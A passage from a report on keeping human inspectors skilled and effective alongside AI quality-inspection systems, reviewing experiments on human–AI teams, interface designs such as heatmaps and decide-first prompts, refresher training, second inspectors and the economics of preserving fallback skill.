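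The pattern has persisted with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

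These experiments may underestimate what people can contribute once they know a system well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback on the right answers. Studies that gave feedback reported somewhat better combined results (g = 0.12, against −0.17 without it), but both figures are uncertain and other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Over the years an inspector sees thousands of parts, but may get little more feedback than the participants in those experiments did if nobody reports which accepted parts later failed.

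*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes from this kind of evidence that organisations should automate openly where people add nothing, instead of having them review a stronger system as a formality. A plant that does this should also stop asking inspectors to sign for the result, because otherwise it would hold them responsible for using a skill it no longer pays for.

### When the algorithm stops being right

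The efficiency case depends on the algorithm staying dependable. Breakdowns are the obvious risk, but they don't always justify maintaining a skill. If a camera fails for two hours, the plant may be able to hold the parts until someone repairs it.

Changes that nobody notices are more dangerous. A new lamp may cast harder shadows, or a new supplier's castings may have a duller surface. The algorithm's scores may still look normal even if it has started to miss cracks. For a new product, someone also has to decide which marks are defects before there are any examples to train the algorithm on.

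High average accuracy can hide this kind of weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, they answered all four variants correctly four times each in 85.8% of the groups.

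Failing one variant only weakly predicted failure on the others, so a model that handles one picture may still fail on a very similar one. About 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

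Neither test measures how well a factory algorithm works. Kelly and colleagues tested general models on questions they had chosen partly because some model got them wrong. A dedicated inspection system checks a narrow range of parts from a fixed position and normally gives the same answer for the same image. About half of the models' shortfall in consistency came from answering the same question differently on different tries, which an inspection system would mostly avoid. The other half came from questions a model got wrong every time. An inspection system could similarly miss a crack every time if it was in a place where the training images never showed one.

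The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable, either. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on the variants. The better reason to keep their skill is that they make different mistakes from models. People tended to do best on the types of question where models did worst, although the researchers had picked the questions to make models fail.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that mixed people and AI did best because people and AI made different errors. But in the British mammography experiment, readers and software tended to miss the same cancers. A plant would have to compare the defects its inspectors miss with those its algorithm misses.

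Inspectors also need skill to audit the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm catches 93 of 100 defective parts and auditors then search the parts it passed. If they find 85% of the seven missed defects, the algorithm's detection rate will appear to be 94.0%. If their skill declines and they find only 75%, the rate will appear to rise to 94.7%, although the algorithm has not changed. A laboratory test that reveals every defect would avoid this problem, but such tests can be slow or destroy the part.

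### A model of the human fallback

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how much skill a firm would choose to maintain. In each of the model's two periods, the AI works with probability 1 − π and completes a share α of tasks correctly. With probability π it fails, and a worker who can complete a share s of tasks takes over.

The firm chooses the worker's engagement, h, from 0 (leave everything to the AI) to 1 (involve the worker fully). When the AI works, the share of tasks completed correctly is

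α + δh(s − α)

where δ is the influence of the worker's involvement. The model concentrates on workers who are less capable than the AI, so involving them lowers output now. In return, it raises the skill they take into the next period:

next skill = s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

A worker's skill stays level when their engagement, h, equals γ/(φπ + γ), where γ is the rate of erosion, φ is the strength of learning and π is the AI's failure rate. Two of the paper's illustrations set φ at 0.5 and γ at 0.3. With those values, a worker needs an engagement of 0.57 to maintain their skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 0.92 if it fails only 5% of the time. The required engagement rises as the AI becomes more reliable, which is a mathematical form of Bainbridge's irony.

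The first case is a firm whose workers cannot leave. In the first period, the firm involves workers just enough to bring them to a target skill. Beyond that target, the lost output and higher wages would cost more than the extra skill would earn when the AI fails. The firm involves the least skilled workers most, because they are furthest below the target and their skill costs the least to build. The second period is the last, so the firm has no reason to build more skill and leaves everything to the AI.

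The target skill level depends on how often the AI will fail in the second period, but not on how well it will perform when it works. In one of the paper's illustrations, the AI's capability in the first period is 0.5. If the AI will fail 35% of the time in the second period, the formula gives a target of about 0.25. At 30%, the target drops to about 0.08, and at 10% the firm stops involving these workers altogether. A firm in this model can therefore let workers' skill decline without making a mistake.

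### Why a firm might invest too little

Workers can take general skills to another employer. To study this, Singh and colleagues add a second, identical firm to their model. Both firms pay the same market wage for a given level of skill, and workers choose between them again before the second period. Each firm therefore expects half the profit from a worker's skill, but the firm that trained the worker bears the whole cost.

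If workers care little about how much skill a job builds, both firms usually involve them less, and never more, than the firm whose workers could not leave. The economist Gary Becker made a similar argument about general training in 1962. In one numerical example, one firm fully involves its workers and the other doesn't involve them at all. The second earns more per worker, 7.73 against 7.47, because it benefits from skill the first firm paid for.

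Worker mobility can also encourage training. If workers strongly prefer jobs that build skill, a firm can attract them by keeping them involved. The firm then has the strongest reason to involve workers just below the AI's level, because doing so reduces output only slightly and these workers' future pay rises most with additional skill. The least skilled workers, whom the first firm involved most, may get the least practice.

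This suggests that a plant will be more reluctant to pay for inspection skills its competitors can use. An ultrasonic technician can use a general ability to interpret signals at many employers. Knowing where one plant's castings usually crack is useful mainly at that plant, so the plant has a stronger reason to preserve that knowledge.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone knows when the AI has failed. In the model, a worker who is less capable than the AI can only make its output worse while the AI is working. But the hybrid inspection studies suggest that even a weaker inspector can catch some of the algorithm's misses, so involving one could improve results immediately. The model therefore probably undervalues skill where people can catch algorithmic errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

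In the model, the firm limits skill partly because skilled workers earn more. That reason would disappear in a plant that paid all its inspectors the same. The model also assumes that people learn most when the AI sometimes works and sometimes fails. When Singh and colleagues tried other patterns of learning, some of their results weakened or disappeared. Nobody knows how fast inspectors actually lose skill, because there is so little field evidence of decline.

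### When practice pays for itself

A plant can estimate whether practice is worthwhile by calculating how many defective parts its inspectors face without the algorithm. Suppose it makes one million parts a year and inspects 2% of them, or 20,000, without the algorithm because of breakdowns, new products or other exceptions. If 2% of those are defective, inspectors face 400 defective parts a year without help.

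With practice, the inspectors catch 85% of defects and miss 60 a year. Without it, they catch 75% and miss 100. The lost skill therefore lets 40 more defects through each year, which cost €20,000 at €500 each. Giving each of the 20 inspectors two hours of practice a month at €40 an hour costs €19,200 a year, so the plant gains €800.

The answer changes quickly with the cost of an escape:

| Cost of one escape | Cost of 40 extra escapes | Net result of practising |
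|---|---|---|
| €20 | €800 | €18,400 loss |
| €480 | €19,200 | Break-even |
| €500 | €20,000 | €800 gain |
| €10,000 | €400,000 | €380,800 gain |

A maker of cheap plastic clips can probably let its inspectors lose the skill, but a maker of brake parts probably can't, even if its algorithm is just as reliable. If the algorithm goes down and the brake plant can wait for it to be restored, waiting may be better than relying on inspectors. Even practised inspectors would miss 60 of the 400 defective parts, while an algorithm that catches 93% would miss 28. Keeping inspectors in practice is most valuable when the plant can't wait, or when the algorithm doesn't work on the parts in question.

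If practice prevents only half of the decline, the break-even cost of an escape doubles to €960. If the plant inspects only 0.5% of its parts unaided, the break-even cost rises to €1,920.

Skill may also help while the algorithm is running. Of the other 980,000 parts, 19,600 are defective and the algorithm misses 1,372. If inspectors see every part and practice helps them catch an extra 3% of those missed defects, that prevents another 41 escapes and would halve the break-even cost to about €240. This benefit disappears on a screening line, where inspectors don't see every part.

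An annual average can also hide bad timing. Two per cent of a year is about a week, and if all the unaided inspection happens in one week, the 40 extra escapes could reach the same customer within days and cost far more than 40 separate complaints.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation includes the plant's costs but not the inspectors' losses. In Singh and colleagues' model, wages rise with skill, so a worker whose skill erodes earns less later. Suppose the 20 inspectors each work 1,600 hours a year at the same €40 an hour. A 2% fall in pay would cost them €25,600 a year in total, which is more than the cost of the practice programme, and the plant would record it as a saving.

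Automation doesn't always lower pay. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes work by Autor and Thompson in which the effect on expertise depends on which tasks are automated. Automating routine measuring leaves work that requires more expertise, and pay may rise. If a system takes over a search that people need years to learn, newcomers can replace experienced inspectors more easily. The same review cites a study of 25,000 Danish workers that found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours two years into adoption. Chatbots differ from inspection systems, but the result is a reason not to assume that pay will fall.

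Skill also gives inspectors bargaining power. A plant that can't keep shipping during a breakdown without its inspectors has a reason to listen to them. If nobody at the plant can work without the algorithm, some of that power passes to the algorithm's supplier, as happened when AccComp needed its software vendor's consultants.

Job satisfaction could rise or fall. Silverline's operators reported less physical effort, but several felt less engaged. Some inspectors would happily give up hours at a microscope, while others would miss the part of the job they were best at. A plant could ask its inspectors which tasks they want to keep before deciding which skills are worth paying for.

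## Which interface designs help inspectors judge for themselves?

A plant that wants its inspectors to keep using their own judgement can start with the design of the screen. A screen that shows only the system's verdict gives inspectors little basis for assessing it. Other designs show where the suspected defect is, ask for the inspector's own verdict first, or sometimes withhold advice. Researchers have tested several of these designs, but nearly always by measuring how well people perform during a single session with the aid.

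### A heatmap at Siemens

The best factory evidence is the Siemens experiment, for which Senoner and colleagues recruited everyone available on one shift at a plant in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. Of the 56 people who took part, six ran out of time and two approved every product, which left 48 for the analysis. They had an average of 13.8 years' work experience and knew the products well.

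Each of the 48 workers judged 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. Every worker saw the algorithm's quality score for each board and a picture of a faultless board. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the areas where the algorithm suspected a defect. The scores were the same in both groups. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the algorithm could be wrong.

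Since 86% of the boards were sound, someone who approved everything would have been right 86% of the time. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives sound and defective boards equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of sound boards approved + share of defective boards rejected)

Approving everything scores only 50% on this measure. The results were:

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Algorithm alone |
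|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Time per image | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | – |

The small difference in speed could easily be chance. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the algorithm alone.

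Most of the improvement with heatmaps came from workers wrongly overruling the algorithm less often. The algorithm's results imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and flagging three sound boards. Workers with heatmaps corrected an average of 4.8 of these errors, compared with 4.3 for workers who saw only the score. On the other 195 boards, workers with heatmaps wrongly overruled the algorithm about three times, compared with about 13 times for workers who saw only the score.

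Workers with heatmaps let through about two defective boards each, the same number as the algorithm alone. They caught nearly all the defects it had missed, but approved about two defective boards that it had correctly flagged. They beat the algorithm because they rejected fewer than one sound board each, while it flagged three. The heatmap would therefore have reduced scrap compared with the algorithm alone, but customers would have received just as many defective boards.

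The experiment had no group working without the algorithm, so it is unclear whether the score by itself helped or hindered. A single 35-minute session also cannot show any effect on skill months later.

### Checking or persuading

In the same paper's second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without.

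One way to tell whether an explanation helps people check is to compare how often they accept correct advice with how often they accept wrong advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the difference "action discrimination". Applied to both of the heatmap experiments, it gives:

| | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
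| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 |
| Factory workers, heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 |
| Radiologists, heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 |

The heatmap made factory workers better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. It mostly made radiologists more likely to agree with the algorithm, whether or not it was right. Their accuracy still improved because the algorithm was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. The figures for wrong predictions come from five images in each experiment, so a different five might have given different results.

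The difference probably depends largely on how easy the explanation is to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking it took less effort than doing the task. A Siemens worker could quickly compare the highlighted spot with the picture of a faultless board. A radiologist looking at a highlighted shadow still had to decide whether it was a lesion, which is the hard part of the job.

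Written reasons can persuade people without giving them anything to check. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which people screened entries to a competition run by MIT Solve, a programme for social ventures. AI recommendations alone improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made them follow the advice more often but did not improve their decisions further.

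A single explanation can contain both kinds of information. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added written explanations to heatmaps, including one from the Siemens task. The text for that heatmap included advice to look for a missing or misaligned component in the bright area on the left of the board, which inspectors could check. It also included the original experiment's finding that heatmaps raised accuracy, which might increase inspectors' trust but could not help them judge that board. The study measured people's trust in the heatmaps and how well they felt they understood them, so a persuasive text could score well even if it led to worse decisions.

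Reference material can also help people check. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models*, detailed information about defects did not significantly improve testers' accuracy on its own, but when testers also had the AI's help, it reduced some of the harm from the AI's errors. Both groups at Siemens had a reference picture, which may be one reason they overruled so many of the wrong predictions.

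### A box in the wrong place

An algorithm can be right that a part is defective but highlight the wrong spot. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) studied this in a simulated chocolate factory. Participants had five seconds to decide whether a mould of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. They first read the system's verdict, and in half the experiment a red box also marked the suspected fault.

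The researchers ran two experiments with 30 people each. The second used only fractures, the hardest fault to see:

| Faulty moulds that the system had called faulty | Errors without a box | Errors with a box |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Box on a sound bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |

When the box was in the wrong place, people approved more than half of the faulty moulds, even though the system had correctly reported a fault. Eye-tracking helps explain why. With a misplaced box, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds with no box, and they looked at the actual fault in 54% of cases instead of 75%. Many apparently checked the box, found a sound bar and stopped searching too soon. They were not simply deferring to the system, because accepting its verdict would have given them the right answer.

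Correct boxes were much more common than misplaced ones, so across all moulds the boxes cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5%. A plant that looked only at this average would miss the problem, so it would need to measure how often the highlight is in the right place as well as how often the verdict is right. Eye tracking showed that Silverline's operators looked at the hood less often. Ünal and colleagues took this as a sign of less visual work, but the operators may have been searching less.

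### Explanations on a press line

The nearest study of process operators is much weaker. Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, tested three experienced press-line operators from a car-industry plant on a simulated control panel. An algorithm warned them of possible faults, having been trained on a month of data from a hydraulic press, including pressure, vibration and oil temperature. The operators handled the same four fault scenarios with two interfaces. One showed only warnings and error codes, and the other also showed likely causes, how confident the system was and what to do.

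Apak measured response time, decision accuracy, workload (NASA Task Load Index) and trust (a 12-item questionnaire). According to the paper, operators worked harder to interpret the bare warnings and trusted them less consistently, while the explanations helped them understand the situation better. The paper gives no figures for these findings, and situational awareness was not among the listed measures. Since the operators saw every fault twice, practice could also explain some of the benefit, depending on which interface they used first. The study is a reasonable pilot for a larger experiment, but it cannot show that explanations improve maintenance decisions.

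### Can a highlight teach?

Highlighting defects could also train people to see them unaided. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 576 medical trainees in China. Its design is close to the test that Macnamara and colleagues had proposed for novices. After a lecture and a short workshop, the trainees judged whether growths in 30 lung scans were cancerous. The AI outlined each growth, estimated the probability of cancer and listed measurements such as size.

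In the second experiment, one group had the AI for only the first 15 scans. On the remaining 15, these trainees got 87.7% right, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had the AI. Another group, which had seen only outlines and probabilities, and only during the workshop, got 82.4% right.

This looks like the opposite of what Liu et al. found when they took away an assistant that had been solving fraction problems. He et al. suggest that the AI's answers did not replace the trainees' own thinking because the scan stayed in view, so trainees could connect each answer with what they saw. The trainees also had a reason to try hard, since the top 3% won a cash prize. If keeping the scan in view did help, an inspector should learn more from a heatmap on a clear image of the part than from a screen that shows only "reject".

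The AI also had drawbacks. In the first experiment, trainees who had it only while judging the scans raised fewer false alarms, but they detected about 71% of the cancers, compared with 79% for trainees who never had it. Trainees who had it only during the workshop did better individually, but they tended to make the same mistakes as one another. That would make a second inspector's opinion less useful in a plant where everyone had trained with the same algorithm.

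These were novices tested soon after using the aid, and experienced inspectors may have less to learn from a highlight.

### Making people think first

Other designs change the timing of the advice. In medicine and aviation, checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements and make people think again. Psychologists call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

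In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one forcing design, people decided first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In another, they had to click a button to see the advice, and in a third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the advice and its explanation immediately, or had no AI.

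| | Advice at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right on meals where the AI was wrong, but people without any AI did much better on those meals. Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all meals, so it must have led people to reject some good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it.

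Those gains and losses roughly cancelled out because the AI was wrong on one meal in four. The Siemens algorithm was wrong on only one board in 40, so the same tradeoff would lose many more correct decisions than it gained. A plant might still accept that if the extra mistakes were mostly false rejects and the errors caught were dangerous escapes.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice. Those who trusted and liked their system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a plant that chose the interface its inspectors preferred could easily pick the wrong one. Overall, the forcing designs helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than those who don't.

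Newer evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs worked least well for people who do not enjoy thinking hard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

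Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so the choice between them depends partly on what suits the work:

- Deciding first makes the inspector search every part and leaves a record of an independent verdict. If an inspector disagrees with the algorithm on 20 of 200 boards and takes ten seconds to look at each again, the second looks add just over three minutes. The first look may also take longer, because the inspector has no highlight to guide it. In the chocolate experiment, decisions took an average of 3.4 seconds without boxes and 2.2 seconds with them.
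- Advice on request saves time on easy parts and avoids irritating people with advice they did not want. But an inspector who has overlooked a crack and feels sure that the part is sound has no reason to ask.
- A delay is simple to add, but waiting 30 seconds per part would be impossible on most lines. An inspector may also spend the time looking at something else.

Deciding first can make people too attached to their own answer. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people revising their beliefs after AI advice continue to give weight to their first assessment, even though the AI is often more accurate. Overconfident people may start with too strong a view and then give it too much weight. Almog's freelancers also decided first, and kept their own answer in more than a third of disagreements with a more accurate AI.

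Evidence from sleep recordings is more encouraging. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* recommends using the AI mainly as a quality check after specialists have marked a recording themselves. Deciding first should also suit NDT, where inspectors already write a report that an algorithm could check for missing indications. None of these studies tested whether deciding first preserves skill, although it gives inspectors practice that they lose on a screening line.

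### Saying how sure the algorithm is

An uncertainty display is meant to direct an inspector's attention to the parts where the algorithm is most likely to be wrong. This works only if the stated confidence matches how often the algorithm is right. If it reports 80% confidence for each of 100 parts, it should be right on about 80 of them. The Siemens quality score did not work this way, and workers had to treat even a score of 85 out of 100 as a warning.

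In the meal experiment, some people who received immediate advice also saw a message such as "The AI is 60% confident" when the AI was unsure. They did no better than people who saw only the explanation. A newer experiment, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, asked 210 people to respond to an AI's output in a task that involved placing objects on a board. But here, decisions were among the best when the AI hedged its statements, although people found this version less smooth to use. They found a version with generic output the smoothest and accepted almost everything it produced.

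People may not accept a system's stated percentage of certainty as accurate. Some participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) did not understand how the system calculated this percentage, and others noticed that it did not match the quality of the answers. Many used it as a rough hint. Inspectors who rarely learn which accepted parts later failed would find it even harder to judge whether the percentage was accurate.

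Oppermann and colleagues propose that when the algorithm is unsure, the screen should show similar parts that both it and human inspectors have already labelled. An inspector could then see, for example, that colleagues had passed nine out of ten similar scratches, which is easier to use than a confidence figure of 62%. Disagreements between the algorithm and inspectors would also feed into later estimates of uncertainty. Nobody has tested this design yet, and even a well-calibrated display cannot help with defects that the algorithm confidently misses.

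### Leaving some decisions without advice

A system can also withhold its advice on some items. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. They chose an option, then usually saw advice from an AI and could change their mind. One group saw the message "No advice available" on two of the decisions. The researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's choice on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

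| | Always advised | Sometimes not advised |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts were the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest. They seemed to find the task less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes gave no advice, and they became more willing to consider the advice it did give. The smaller drop in mental demand among the other participants could be due to chance.

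Part of this effect may have come from the advice given to the comparison group. On two decisions, the AI always told those participants to switch to a different option, even if their choice was just as good. That may have annoyed people who thought they knew the subject, in which case the benefit came from avoiding pointless advice. The AI's advice was also always sound, so the experiment cannot show whether withholding some of it helps people catch errors.

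This design could help with experienced inspectors who have come to ignore an algorithm because of its false alarms, as most of the late-career endoscopists had. But an inspector must be able to tell whether the algorithm has approved an item or just given no output. Some of the mammography readers may have taken the lack of marks on an X-ray as evidence that it was normal, and an inspector could read a blank screen the same way.

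Withholding advice also gives inspectors some practice, but how much depends on which parts the system leaves to them. If it withholds advice only when its confidence is low, they practise on the hardest parts and few ordinary ones. Scheduled work without the algorithm would avoid this, but that depends on how a plant organises the job rather than on the interface.

Since experts and novices may respond differently, a system could adapt to each user. Yang and Ma (2026) propose in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* that an AI add more warnings where the user knows less. When they gave language models the profile of a computing specialist, the models intervened on 3% of questions about computing and all of those about medicine and law. No people took part, so it is unknown whether the warnings would improve decisions. A factory version would need an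 up-to-date record of each inspector's strengths, which a works council might see as performance monitoring.

### The designs compared

In this table, "untested" means that none of these experiments measured the outcome:

| Design | Catching errors now | Retaining skill | Effort | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap or box | Better at Siemens, no better for radiologists, and more missed faults when the box was misplaced | Novices improved in the short term; untested in experienced inspectors and over months | Less searching | Same at Siemens, faster in the chocolate experiment |
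| Written reasons | More agreement without better decisions in the MIT Solve experiment | Untested | Reportedly lower for three press operators | Measured on the press line, but no figures given |
| Deciding before seeing advice | Better than immediate advice for meals | Untested | Rated more complex | Untested |
| Advice on request | Better than immediate advice for meals | Untested | Rated more complex | Untested |
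| 30-second delay | Better than immediate advice for meals | Untested | Rated more complex | Up to 30 seconds slower per item |
| Stated uncertainty | No gain for meals, better in the board task | Untested | Felt less smooth | Untested |
| No advice on some items | Untested | Untested | Lower for self-rated experts | Untested |

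## Which work arrangements keep skill and authority in use?

Software can prompt inspectors for their own verdict, but they also need time to form one, ordinary parts to practise on and permission to hold a batch, which depend on schedules, training and rules rather than screen design. Refresher training has the best evidence, while there is hardly any for the rules meant to protect inspectors' authority.

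### Half an hour of practice

The most useful experiments come from process control. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) reports three experiments, each with 80 engineering students who were taught to start up a simulated waste-water plant by opening valves and switching on heaters in the right order. In the first, the 13 steps always came in the same order. In the second, further steps depended on the temperature, and in the third, students had to run two sequences at once.

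The first training session took two hours. A week later, three of the four groups in each experiment had a refresher lasting about 30 minutes. One group practised four start-ups with the manual. Another did a single start-up from memory, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on it. The third did computer exercises, such as putting the steps in order, without running the plant. In the third week, everyone started the plant without help. The table gives the average share of possible mistakes that students made and how much purified gas they produced:

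| Refresher | Fixed order | Order depends on temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26%, 207 litres | 35%, 106 litres | 35%, 294 litres |
| Test from memory | 39%, 135 litres | 60%, 160 litres | 48%, 159 litres |
| Exercises | 42%, 113 litres | 60%, 1 litre | 43%, 157 litres |
| None | 53%, 83 litres | 67%, 19 litres | 64%, 44 litres |

Across all three experiments, students who had a refresher made significantly fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice worked better than the test. But practice also involved four start-ups instead of one, so repetition alone could explain its advantage. In the second experiment, the refreshers taken together did not significantly improve either measure.

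Even the students who practised produced much less than they had in week 1, when the groups averaged between 329 and 435 litres. Frank and Kluge's comparison overstates the decline, because it uses each student's best of four attempts in week 1 but their first attempt in week 3. This doesn't affect the differences between the groups in week 3.

*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) reviews 58 studies and concludes that any refresher is better than none, although some skill still fades. It recommends hands-on practice for novices. Experienced operators may gain more from training in how the parts of a system affect one another. In one of the studies, the skill that faded most despite practice was a simple, standardised one that the operators knew best. Nobody has explained this, but it is a reason to include easy tasks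 in refreshers.

There is less evidence from working plants. *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein et al., 2025) tested short refreshers in the chemical industry, which has no standard for them comparable to those in aviation and shipping. In one study, practising emergencies in virtual reality helped 24 trainee technicians make fewer errors and respond faster. Individual practice may also be more useful than team drills. Arthur et al. (2025) found that a little individual practice after a period without using a skill helped teams maintain their performance, but a little team practice did not help individuals maintain theirs.

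For new inspectors, these results suggest a first unaided session within a week of training and about half an hour a week after that. The weekly half hour is 1.25% of a 40-hour week, or roughly the two hours a month in the earlier break-even calculation. The results come from students who had learned a task two weeks before, so they can't be used to set an interval for experienced inspectors. A plant could start those inspectors with monthly sessions and adjust the interval according to how they do on a set of test parts. The students also had to remember a procedure, which is closer to adjusting a process or switching a line to manual inspection than to spotting a crack.

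Inspectors can practise on the live line without letting many more defects through if the algorithm scores the same parts without showing them its results, and someone re-examines any disagreements before the parts leave. The inspectors also find out which of their judgements were right. At five seconds a part, an inspector can check 360 parts in half an hour, but only about seven of them would be defective on the invented line. That is enough practice to stay familiar with ordinary parts, but seven defects are far too few to measure anyone's skill.

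### Training with an aid that can fail

How much an AI does during training can affect what newcomers learn. In *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, 102 people trained on a quality control task with an AI that either made the decisions or only helped them decide. Full automation reduced trainees' motivation, engagement and sense of autonomy, and led them to acquire less skill. Those who had made the decisions themselves adapted better when the AI failed.

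The experiment is unusually close to quality work, and it suggests that new inspectors should decide for themselves during training, even if the algorithm will later decide most cases. Output will probably be lower while they learn. The participants were learning a task, so the result may not apply to inspectors with twenty years' experience.

Trainers can also show people the aid's mistakes. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process control system with the help of a fault-diagnosis aid. Some participants saw wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid could be wrong. Those who saw wrong diagnoses checked more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis, though still not all of it. A warning alone did little in the personnel-selection experiment, so experiencing the aid's mistakes may work better.

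Showing trainees an aid's mistakes can put them off a good aid. Bertović describes studies of military target detection by Dzindolet and colleagues in which 67% to 84% of participants underused the aid after seeing it fail. She adds that people tend to reject an aid that makes a mistake on an easy task. A trainer should therefore choose mistakes that are typical of the algorithm, such as missed cracks near bolt holes, and mix them with many parts that it judged correctly. An exercise with thirty parts at 20 seconds each would take ten minutes. It should help inspectors catch the algorithm's errors, but it is too little practice to preserve their ability to search for defects themselves.

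### A second inspector

Plants often have a second person check safety-critical parts. Psychologists have found that people tend to make less effort in a group than alone, which they call social loafing. Bertović expected to find it in non-destructive testing (NDT).

In her first experiment, 29 people, mostly trainees, searched 20 ultrasonic images containing 37 indications. Everyone did the task twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would repeat the work. They did equally well both times. On average, they missed one indication, and they got five sizes wrong when they thought they were alone and six when they expected a partner.

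In the second experiment, described earlier, people checked another inspector's report and did no worse when told that the inspector was very experienced. The report missed three indications, gave eight wrong sizes and included two false alarms. Bertović had meant to include only nine errors and discovered the others afterwards. People told of the inspector's experience did not rate the work any higher, probably because they could see how bad it was.

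Bertović suggests that people kept up their effort because they found the task interesting, they took part alongside classmates or colleagues, and the components were for storing nuclear waste. In the first experiment, people may also have treated two almost identical tasks in the same way.

She still recommends keeping the two judgements independent, because other researchers did find a loss of effort. In an experiment by Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel, people who believed someone else was also monitoring an automated system checked it less, which made them more likely to miss a failure. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were no better than individuals at avoiding errors caused by a faulty aid. Inspectors may also expect little from a second inspection. In a 1986 survey, 66% of NDT inspectors thought it unlikely they would find something another inspector had missed.

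Suppose each of two inspectors misses 25% of defects. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 6% of defects get past both. If the second inspector trusts the first one's report and finds only a third of the defects the first missed, about 17% get past both.

To keep the judgements independent, a plant should not tell the second inspector who did the first inspection or what that person found. This applies even when the plant wants a critical flaw confirmed. German nuclear standards require the plant's inspector and the authority's inspector to carry out certain manual ultrasonic tests independently and then discuss their results. In other industries, the check is often a supervisor reading the report, a practice Bertović considers flawed.

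Inspecting every part a second time doubles the labour, so many plants could afford to repeat inspections only for critical parts or a sample. Repeating 5% of inspections adds 5% to inspection time and gives the plant a continuing estimate of how many defects its inspectors miss. If the second inspector works without the algorithm, they also get practice.

### Planted defects

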